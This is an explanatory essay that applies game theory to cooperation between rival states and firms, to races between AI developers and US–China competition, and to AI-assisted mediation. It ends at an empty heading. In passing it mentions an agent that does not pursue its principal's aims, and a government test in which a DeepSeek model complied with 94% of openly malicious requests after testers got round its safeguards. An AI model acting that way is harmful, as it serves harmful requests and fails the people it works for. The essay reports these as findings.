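# Cooperative AI and cooperation between rival states and firms

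## What stops rivals from cooperating when both would gain?

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how artificial intelligence can help people, organisations and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) set out the field's agenda and, according to GovAI, an AI governance research institute, led to a $15 million foundation to support work on it. Economists and political scientists have studied the underlying problem since the early Cold War, and people who write about AI and rivalry mostly use their tools. Two governments may both want fewer missiles, and two companies may both want to spend less on competing for the same customers, yet neither cuts back, because each fears that the other will carry on.

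Rivals usually share some interests. The simplest games, with two players who have two options each, come in 144 types, depending on how the players rank the outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the players share some interest in the overwhelming majority of them. Adding a third player usually gives some pair a reason to work together, if only against the third. For most rivals, then, a better deal exists, and the difficulty is reaching it and keeping it.

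### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of rivals failing to cooperate when both would gain. Most accounts credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, who persuaded colleagues to play it a hundred times in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In an arms treaty, cooperating means keeping to the limit and defecting means building in secret. Suppose a player gets 5 for defecting alone (the temptation, T), 3 when both cooperate (the reward, R), 1 when both defect (the punishment, P) and 0 for cooperating alone (the sucker's payoff, S). Each player then does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 instead of 3.

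| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

The players fail to cooperate even though each knows all the payoffs. Talking beforehand would not help, because either player could promise to cooperate and then gain by breaking the promise. Taking turns would not help either. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's labour, but whoever gets help first has no reason to return it, so the other never offers any and both lose their harvests.

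If the temptation payoff falls from 5 to 2 and the other payoffs stay the same, cooperating with a cooperator yields 3 and defecting yields 2. Against a defector, cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields 1. Each side now wants to cooperate if it expects the other to. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau about hunters who can catch a stag only together. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, then A should cooperate when 3p ≥ 2p + (1 − p), that is, when p is at least one half. Other payoffs require more confidence. In one version, a hunter gets 4 for a shared stag and 3 for a hare whatever the partner does, so hunting the stag makes sense only if the partner is at least 75% likely to join.

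In an assurance game such as the stag hunt, two sensible players can still both defect because each expects the other to. A visible first move easily solves this, since if one hunter sets off after the stag, the other does best to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, a visible first move only invites exploitation. Rivals often cannot tell which game they are in. A government that would gladly keep a treaty if its rival did still has good reason to defect when it believes the rival has a temptation payoff of 5 and so would gain more by cheating.

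### Repeated play and the chance of detection

States and firms usually deal with each other more than once, so each can punish the other later for what it does now. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The winning program, tit for tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's last move. Its reputation has since declined, and it came fourteenth of fifty in a close replication two decades later, but the basic point still holds. Cooperation can be worthwhile if players care enough about the future and find out about cheating.

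Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight each side gives to the next period relative to the present one. This weight can also be read as the probability that the relationship continues. Let q, the detection probability, be the chance in each period that a side notices the other's violation. Suppose both sides follow the grim trigger rule, under which each cooperates until it notices a violation and then defects forever.

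A side that always cooperates receives R in every period, which is worth R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d). A side that cheats receives T now. With probability q the other side notices, and both receive P in every later period. With probability 1 − q nobody notices, and the cheater starts the next period exactly where it started this one. Writing V for the value of cheating:

V = T + d [ q · P/(1 − d) + (1 − q) · V ]

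Cooperation is stable if R/(1 − d) is at least as large as V. Solving for V and rearranging gives

dq(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)

The gain from cheating in any one period is T − R. Once discovered, the cheater loses R − P in every later period. The left-hand side is this loss weighted by the chance of discovery and by how much the cheater cares about the future.

With d = 0.9 and the payoffs above, the condition becomes 1.8q ≥ 0.2, so q must be at least 0.11. At that threshold, a violation gains nothing even though it would go unnoticed for nine periods on average. The threshold is sensitive to the other terms. If d falls to 0.5, detection must be certain. If d stays at 0.9 but the temptation T rises from 5 to 12, the required q rises to 0.5, and once T exceeds 21 even certain detection cannot make cooperation stable. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) contains a theorem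 that sufficiently patient parties can sustain compliance under perfect monitoring, where each side learns after every round whether the other broke the contract. With the payoffs here, "sufficiently patient" means d of at least 0.5.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that a regime's q is only as high as its weakest part allows, because a rational cheater picks the route where inspectors are least likely to look. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of spotting a violation at a large site and a 5% chance at a small one. The relevant q is then about 0.05, which fails the test at d = 0.9. Wittman, in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (1989), found that states will use verification technology less often as it improves. This follows from the usual logic of inspection games, since fewer visits are enough to deter a violation when each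 visit is more likely to expose one.

The condition depends on several assumptions that real rivals may not meet. It leaves out false alarms, though under a grim trigger one mistaken accusation would end cooperation for good. It also assumes an open-ended future. If both sides know which round is the last, they will defect in it, so they have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Finally, it assumes that a betrayed party survives to retaliate, which is why S does not appear in the formula.

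Even where the condition holds and cooperation can be stable, mutual defection remains stable too, since nobody gains by cooperating alone. The same is true in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries that might agree to restrain AI development. In its worked case, a 32% chance of exposing a secret advance in time is enough to deter a country from attempting one, although monitors would need about 31 months on average to find it. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Anyone who fears the consequences of a single successful violation will therefore want far more monitoring than deterrence requires, but each country will accept monitoring only while the agreement's benefits to it outweigh the burden of monitoring.

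Before rivals can enforce a deal they have to choose one. The political scientist James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, modelled the two stages together. Two states first hold out for their preferred version of an agreement, and whichever concedes first gets the worse version. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma to enforce it. A long future helps in the second stage, as above, but hurts in the first, because a better deal that lasts for decades is worth a long wait. If the states do not settle at once, the expected delay in his model is

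(x − y) / ( r [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)] )

where x and y are one state's shares of the gains under the two versions, r is the rate at which the states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are their costs of going without a deal. Take shares of 0.7 and 0.3 and costs of 0.5 each. At a discount rate of 10% a year the expected delay is two and a half years. At 2% it is twelve and a half. Lopsided deals are also harder to enforce, since the state with the smaller share has more to gain by cheating.

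### Three reasons why rational rivals fight

War is the extreme case of failed cooperation. It destroys things that both sides value, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995) illustrates this in *Rationalist Explanations for War* with two parties who must divide $100. Either can instead start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon accepts three explanations for how rational leaders could still fail to settle.

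One obstacle is private information, combined with a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose two parties are dividing $100, and each is certain that it would win a fight and come away with $80 after costs. No split can satisfy both. Talking may not resolve this, because a party that wants a better deal has an incentive to exaggerate its strength, and one with a good plan has an incentive to hide it. On the eve of their war in 1904, Russian leaders believed that they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Japan's estimate rested on superior intelligence about Russian weaknesses. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced that its forces were good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

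The commitment problem can arise even when both sides know everything. A deal fails because one side cannot convince others that it will keep its promise when it could gain by breaking it. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repetition cannot help them, however much they care about the future, because the loser of the first round is dead and cannot retaliate later.

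By the same logic, a large first-strike advantage can rule out every peaceful division of the $100. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins 80% of the time. Striking first is then worth $60 to either party, so each needs at least $60 from a peaceful split, which is impossible with only $100 to share. Fearon doubts that advantages this extreme have caused many wars by themselves, noting that even in July 1914 leaders did not reason this way. He thinks it more plausible that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of stable deals, making other obstacles more dangerous. Expected shifts in power create a separate commitment problem, because a rising state cannot easily promise not to use its future strength.

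The third reason, which Fearon finds the least convincing, is that some stakes can't be divided. Only one prince can sit on the Spanish throne, for example. But states can usually add money or other issues to a bargain, or draw lots, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts. A lottery brings back the commitment problem, though, because the loser might not honour the draw.

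### Four capabilities that help

Dafoe and colleagues name four capabilities that parties need in order to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do and why, and it may be all that is missing when one side misjudges the other's preferences. Communication lets players in a stag hunt agree to hunt the stag. Neither is enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where the players need commitment. If A can bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets a payoff of 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it does better to cooperate. Institutions are rules and shared expectations that make the other three easier, or that change the game by altering its payoffs or linking it to other games.

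| Capability | Between states | Between firms |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Governments learn enough about one another's risks and means to share the cost of preparing for pandemics | An investor and an entrepreneur pool what each privately knows before starting a venture |
| Communication | The Moscow–Washington hotline, which the two governments set up after a crisis in which messages could take more than 12 hours | Computers exchange orders over fixed protocols in online commerce |
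| Commitment | An implicit threat protects spy satellites: shoot down ours and we will shoot down yours | A signed contract with penalties for breach |
| Institutions | The World Trade Organization links one trade dispute to many others | Marketplaces publish ratings, so a seller who cheats once loses later customers |

These capabilities can also cause harm. A party that can make credible promises can also make credible threats, and firms that cooperate well may do so at their customers' expense.

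### How firms differ from states

States have no real equivalent of the contract in the table because, as Fearon stresses, no authority above them can police their agreements. Firms can turn to courts, which change the payoffs. Suppose that two firms sign a contract and a court makes a lone defector pay its victim 4. The defector's 5 becomes 1, and the victim's 0 becomes 4. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other firm does, even in a single round. The court doesn't have to be fully reliable. If the victim can prove the breach half the time, the defector's expected payoff is 3, the same as for keeping the contract.

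States have to get the same effect from retaliation, reputation and the value of future dealings, which is why d and q matter so much more to them. But firms cannot always rely on courts. A court can act only on what the contract specifies and the evidence shows, and it may have no power over a firm abroad. It will also refuse to enforce an illegal agreement, and competition law forbids rivals to fix prices together, so the law is an obstacle to some deals that competing firms might want. States, meanwhile, can use domestic law to impose a treaty on their own firms, so only the promise between governments lacks an enforcer.

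### AI as a tool and AI as the subject

AI can play two roles in these problems, which are easy to confuse. It can be a tool for agreements about anything: software that drafts and translates for trade negotiators, a program that releases a payment once both sides have delivered, or a system that searches satellite images for undeclared missile sites. Such a tool can help by raising q, revealing what rivals would otherwise hide, or making a promise harder to break. Some of these tools are agents that act on someone's behalf, and an agent that does not pursue its principal's aims will not help that principal cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues leave that problem to the field of AI alignment and take the parties' aims as given.

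Rivals can also make agreements about AI development itself, such as a limit on how fast they build more capable systems. Human inspectors could check such a limit without using any AI. The important factors here are the size of the payoffs, above all the temptation to gain a secret lead, and whether a lead could grow so large that the loser could never retaliate, as with the gunslingers. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasons to this rivalry and concludes that private information and especially commitment problems add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

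*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reaches a more hopeful view using a simple model of a race between states. In that model, the most stable agreement gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning. Verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead, although sudden defection may look easier under an agreement that relies on it. In the notation above, verification lowers T as well as raising q. An agreement is also more stable if it greatly reduces the chance of a catastrophe, because a state that abandons it has more to lose.

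## Why do AI developers race even when they fear the result?

Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems say publicly that competition makes their work more dangerous. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, lists loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as serious risks, and says that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make them worse. When the essay came out in September, Anthropic was preparing to list its shares and, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was winning that race. A developer that sincerely fears an accident may still hurry if it expects a less careful competitor to build the technology first.

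### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

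A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but a weak team can win by skimping on safety when µ is small.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors think this is close to the real situation in AI research, because organisations know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so it gains ε·se/µ. Against that, it runs an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it wins, which is one time in n. The gain and the cost balance at

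s = µ / (en)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%.

Because both teams cut safety by the same amount, each still wins half the time, but the added risk lowers each team's expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.25. The game is a prisoner's dilemma with many levels of defection instead of one.

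The other two cases have longer formulas. The table gives the chance of disaster in all three when µ = 2.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity both raise the risk. More surprisingly, so does knowledge, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. When all capabilities are public, the risk depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety to s − Δ. Its payoff would then be s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is the level of enmity. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the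 leader sets its safety at Δ/e. If e = 1, a leader with a margin of 0.9 is 90% safe, and one with a margin of 0.1 is only 10% safe. Learning a rival's strength can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how close the two teams are.

There are exceptions. When skill matters little (µ = 0.5) and enmity is low (e = 0.5), two teams run a 67% risk if everyone's capability is public, against 78% if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the strongest of five is rarely weak.

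Armstrong and colleagues recommend that teams merge, share discoveries or agree on common aims, and that researchers favour technical approaches in which neglecting safety saves little time. Their model leaves out a good deal, since it assumes that each team chooses only once, that all teams are equally hostile to one another, and that safety work always slows a team down.

### What later models change

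*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race over many rounds. Developers need a fixed number of steps to reach the prize, and careful ones pay an extra cost and move more slowly. If the prize is 12 steps away and careless developers move 1.5 times as fast, they arrive after 8 rounds instead of 12. The model analyzes near and distant prizes separately. It also assumes that an accident harms only the careless developer that caused it, which gives its rivals a reason to be patient.

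*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes instead that a catastrophe hits everyone. In its model, no catastrophe is large enough to deter developers from rushing, although investment theory normally advises waiting when an irreversible step could go badly wrong. In a simplified version, suppose that whoever deploys first triggers, with probability p, a disaster in which every developer loses D. Going first is worth (1 − p)V − pD, where V is the value of winning. Letting the rival go first is worth (1 − p)L − pD, where L is the value of coming second. The difference is (1 − p)(V − L), which does not depend on D.

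But D drops out only because the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival would hold back when the developer did, restraint would avoid the disaster and its size would matter again. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, describes a model with two players and four quantities: the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. These determine whether both players pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the laggard races to catch up. The laggard stops racing when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would harm it more, but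 cutting its supply of chips does not have that effect.

Companies face a similar choice. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield list five things that make cooperation between AI developers more likely. Four correspond to payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma: a large shared gain from cooperating (a high R), a small loss for a firm that cooperates while its rivals defect (a high S), a small gain from exploiting cooperative rivals (a low T), and a bad result for everyone if all defect (a low P). The fifth is trust that others will cooperate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggest that companies work together on shared research problems, open their development to more scrutiny, reward high safety standards, and correct mistaken beliefs about how much they can cooperate.

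Armstrong's model suggests being selective about what rivals can scrutinize. They may be reassured to see how careful a company is, but learning how capable its models are may show them that the race is close.

### How large is the prize?

Whether repeated play can keep rivals cooperating depends heavily on the size of the prize for defecting. With the payoffs used earlier and a weight on the future, d, of 0.9, cooperation can hold at a temptation payoff T of 5 if the probability of detecting defection, q, is at least 0.11. If T is 15, q must be at least 0.67, and if T is 25, cooperation fails even if detection is certain. A decisive prize may also lower d, because the winner could end the rivalry for good. If d falls to 0.8, cooperation fails at a T of 15 even with certain detection.

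Fear of the result, by contrast, makes cooperation easier. Suppose that a cheater is equally likely to win 25 or to lose control of its AI, an outcome worth −10. Its expected temptation is then 7.5, and a q of 0.25 is enough to make cooperation stable. Whether rivals can agree therefore depends on estimates of how much a lead in AI is worth and how likely the leader is to keep control of its AI.

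In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) sets out what would have to be true for AI to give one state a decisive military advantage. AI's abilities would have to jump very quickly, since other states could keep up or interfere if progress were gradual. AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence by making a rival unable to retaliate.

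Several writers doubt that a lead in AI would bring military domination. Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026), and others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics also matter.

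Current gaps are far shorter than three years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis from December 2026, puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones. But people who expect a decisive prize think it will come from AI systems improving their own successors, and a small lead could then grow fast. Beliefs about the prize affect the decision to race as much as the truth does, and some of the most powerful people involved believe the prize is decisive.

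### Signs of a race in 2025 and 2026

Private AI investment in the United States reached $110 billion in 2025, and China's total was on course for $98 billion, according to Chatham House, a London research institute. An early industry estimate put the biggest data-centre companies' capital spending for 2026 at $527 billion. Karpf notes that Anthropic was telling investors its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Firms that spend this much have to win customers and keep their investors. Chatham House argues that competition which rewards secrecy and speed gives them reasons to resist disclosure rules, limits on capability and outside checks.

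Executives themselves describe the pressure to race. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei that companies "need to pace the frontier", which means deliberately limiting how fast AI becomes more capable. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote in August 2026 about the need to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals".

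President Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited in Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington later that month, he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead over China at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and gave that lead as a reason not to share technology.

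It is less clear that China is running the same race. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race came almost entirely from people associated with the United States. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, which a government fully committed to racing would be unlikely to do. They worry that the story could be self-fulfilling, since China may decide it has to race if it believes the United States is racing.

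### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Many supporters of American leadership say they want it partly for safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States use part of it for extra safety work at the most dangerous moment. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It argues that if Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate.

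Anthropic adds that it matters who leads, because Chinese developers currently take fewer precautions. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models.

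The formula s = Δ/e supports part of this argument, since a leader with a bigger margin can be more cautious. But the margin in Armstrong's model comes from luck, while real developers have to race to get one, and their rivals respond. Amodei accepts that this is a problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that a leading company can do more to pull others towards good practice, for instance by attracting recruits who tell the firms they turned down why they chose Anthropic, but that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

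Katzke and Futerman make a more basic objection. They accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. They then ask what would follow, and find three dangers:

- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would see the leader's project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. Espionage could let the rival keep up instead, but then the lead disappears.
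- **Loss of control.** AI can give a decisive advantage only if it improves extremely fast, which leaves the least time to develop methods of controlling it.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory could therefore end the democracy it was meant to protect.

The first danger is the most relevant to the idea of using a lead to work on safety. A rival has little reason to attack if it does not know about the project or does not understand its significance. Otherwise, Katzke and Futerman argue, it will hold back only if it thinks it has a good chance of winning the race. In that case the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

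One reply is to drop the assumption that the race has a decisive prize. Anthropic says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and describes a continuing contest for advantage. A modest lead would be less likely to provoke an attack, but it would also be worth less, which lowers T and makes an agreement to slow down easier to sustain. So it is hard to claim both that the prize is big enough to rule out restraint and that pursuing it is safe.

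Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. By the same arithmetic as in the stag hunt, a state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11% likely to do so, so even very imperfect monitoring would be enough. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also reject the prisoner's dilemma as a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work). They argue that advocates of racing overrate the benefits of winning and that racing makes rivals more likely to race.

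The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. A government that thinks racing alone is worth 12 is back in a prisoner's dilemma and will race however much it trusts its rival. Trump's remarks suggest that he sees it this way. Even a government that fears disaster may race if it doubts that its rival will hold back. Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will build. A monitored agreement that cut the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

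Rendall and colleagues also question whether a government with a lead would use it to improve safety, and say that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned with human aims. Events in September 2026 support their doubt. Anthropic had argued that talks with China would go best when America was well ahead. Trump believed that it was, and treated this as a reason to keep going.

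### Would slowing down lose the lead?

Amodei wants American developers to slow down without letting China overtake them. According to the article in The New Indian Express, he does not resolve the tension between asking the United States to slow down and asking it to widen its lead.

ChinaTalk argues that the two aims conflict less than they seem to, because Chinese laboratories progress partly by following American ones. They learn from published ideas, copy proven methods, and use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese companies would also wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on automated AI research would shrink America's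 lead but probably not eliminate it. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also predicts that slowing American companies would slow China.

The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete measures safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, while America has about ten times China's computing power. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* replies that this holds only in some possible futures, depending on how fast AI improves, how hard alignment proves, how much regulation slows companies and how soon China could catch up.

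These estimates mostly concern modest delays. Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" to make AI safer, and a lead of six or seven months would not give him that much time if China kept up its present pace. His plan depends on China slowing down too, either because it has less to copy or because it has agreed to.

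## Could AI help rivals find a deal they would both accept?

Rivals often miss deals that both would have accepted because each hides how much it would give up. Fearon gives this as one of his explanations for war. Economists have studied the same problem in a single sale between two people, where they can calculate exactly how much the two lose because of it.

### A buyer and a seller who hide what they would accept

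A seller owns an object that a buyer wants. Between states, the seller might be a government that could close a missile base in return for aid or trade. Each side values the object at some amount between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely, and knows only its own value. In half of all pairings the buyer values the object more than the seller does, so some price would suit both.

Suppose they each name a price in secret. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two, and otherwise they don't trade. Under these rules, a side can gain by misstating its value. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and the buyer honestly names its own value, the seller gains 0.09 on average by naming 0.4. If the seller names 0.6 instead, it loses some sales but gets a better price on the rest, and its average gain rises to 0.12. The buyer has the same reason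 to name too low a price.

When each plays as well as it can against the other, the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer offers two-thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.4 then asks for 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48. They fail to trade, although any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have left both better off.

Under these strategies, the two trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. That happens in (3/4)²/2, or 28%, of all pairings, although both sides could gain from trade in 50%. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no other bargaining rules produce a larger average gain in this example. A simpler rule is to set a fixed price of 1/2 that each side can accept or reject. *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade* (Kang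 and Vondrák, 2019) calculates that this captures three-quarters of the possible gain.

| How the two sides trade | When they trade | Share of pairings that trade | Average gain per pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's value | Whenever the buyer's value is higher | 50% | 0.167 |
| Best possible bargaining rules | Gap of at least 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | Seller's value below 1/2, buyer's above | 25% | 0.125 |
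| Broker who maximises its own profit | Gap of at least 1/2 | 12.5% | 0.083, half of it for the broker |

The lost deals are mostly the least valuable ones, so the best rules still capture 84% of the possible gain. A perfect mediator would therefore add only nine percentage points to what a fixed price captures.

### Why no mediator can recover every deal

Myerson and Satterthwaite also proved a general theorem. Suppose each side's value could lie anywhere within some range, the two ranges overlap, and either side will refuse to take part if it expects to lose. Then, without outside money, no way of bargaining will lead self-interested parties to trade exactly when the buyer values the object more.

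The proof covers every kind of mediator, including AI. Any bargaining procedure, however many rounds, bluffs and go-betweens it has, could be replaced by a mediator that asks each side for its true value, works out how a party with that value would have bargained, and imposes the result. If a side could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained by bargaining differently in the original procedure. So every procedure has the same results as some mediator to whom both sides tell the truth, and it is enough to prove the theorem for those mediators. A more intelligent mediator would not help, because the parties would still have reasons to lie to it.

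A mediator willing to lose money could get both sides to report their values honestly. It would pay the seller the buyer's reported value and charge the buyer the seller's. With values of 0.4 for the seller and 0.6 for the buyer, the seller receives 0.6, the buyer pays 0.4, and the mediator loses 0.2. Neither side can gain by lying, since the price it faces depends only on what the other reports. The mediator loses an average of 1/6 per pairing, which equals the average gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no smaller subsidy would work.

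The best rules also forbid trade when the gap is less than 1/4, even if the mediator knows that both sides would benefit, because the risk of losing the deal discourages exaggeration. Eilat and Pauzner (2021), in *Bilateral trade with a benevolent intermediary*, studied a well-meaning mediator who will not refuse a deal that benefits both sides. In the example above, this mediator does no better than a fixed price. They note that a "hard-wired machine" could commit to refusing such deals. A program with a fixed rule that both sides could read in advance might therefore outperform a well-meaning human, though only by those nine percentage points. An AI system trained to close every beneficial deal would have the same weakness as the human.

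The more promising approach is to change the situation so the theorem's assumptions no longer hold. If evidence showed that the seller's value was at most 0.4 and the buyer's at least 0.5, the ranges would not overlap and both would always accept a price of 0.45. AI auditors that inspected private records without disclosing them might one day supply such evidence.

### Searching across many issues

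The buyer and seller have only a price to settle, but rival governments may have to negotiate dozens of issues. They can miss a good deal because nobody has thought of it. Ten issues with four options each allow more than a million possible deals.

Two sides in a dispute may have room for a trade if they value the issues differently. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had people play an online seller whose customer claims to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The customer wants a refund, and each side has posted a bad review of the other. Each side divides 100 points among the issues by importance. The customer puts 57 on the refund and 14 on keeping its review up, while the average seller puts 39 on refusing the refund and 30 on getting that review removed.

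An obvious compromise is for the seller to refund half the money and the customer to leave the review up. That is worth about 43 points to the customer and 19 to the seller. If the seller instead refunds everything and the customer deletes the review, both do better, with 57 points for the customer and 30 for the seller. Negotiators call this kind of trade logrolling. Finding one takes patience and knowledge of both sides' priorities, which each side may be reluctant to reveal.

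*Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes tools for finding a deal that each side would accept. In one, called fast facilitation, an AI system privately interviews between 3 and 300 people, maps where they agree and disagree, does background research, and circulates a proposal. People approve the proposal or complain, and the system revises it, with more rounds for more important decisions.

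Automated negotiation is more ambitious. Each party tells an AI delegate what it wants. The delegates negotiate through a neutral mediating system, consult the parties when something important and uncertain comes up, and return with a proposal and the reasons it would be hard to get more. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) suggests such systems could find complicated bargains in minutes.

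The private channel to the mediator matters as much as the speed. A government might tell a mediator that it cares little about one of its public demands, but hide this from its rival, who could then offer nothing in return for dropping it. The mediator can look for a package that suits both sides and reveal only that. Forethought acknowledges that impossibility theorems still apply, so a government will sometimes benefit from misleading the mediator. It hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps, helps little, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to recognise.

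Faster search also doesn't prevent the deliberate delay in Fearon's bargaining model, because states may keep holding out for better terms after a mediator has shown them every version of a deal.

### Experiments with AI mediators

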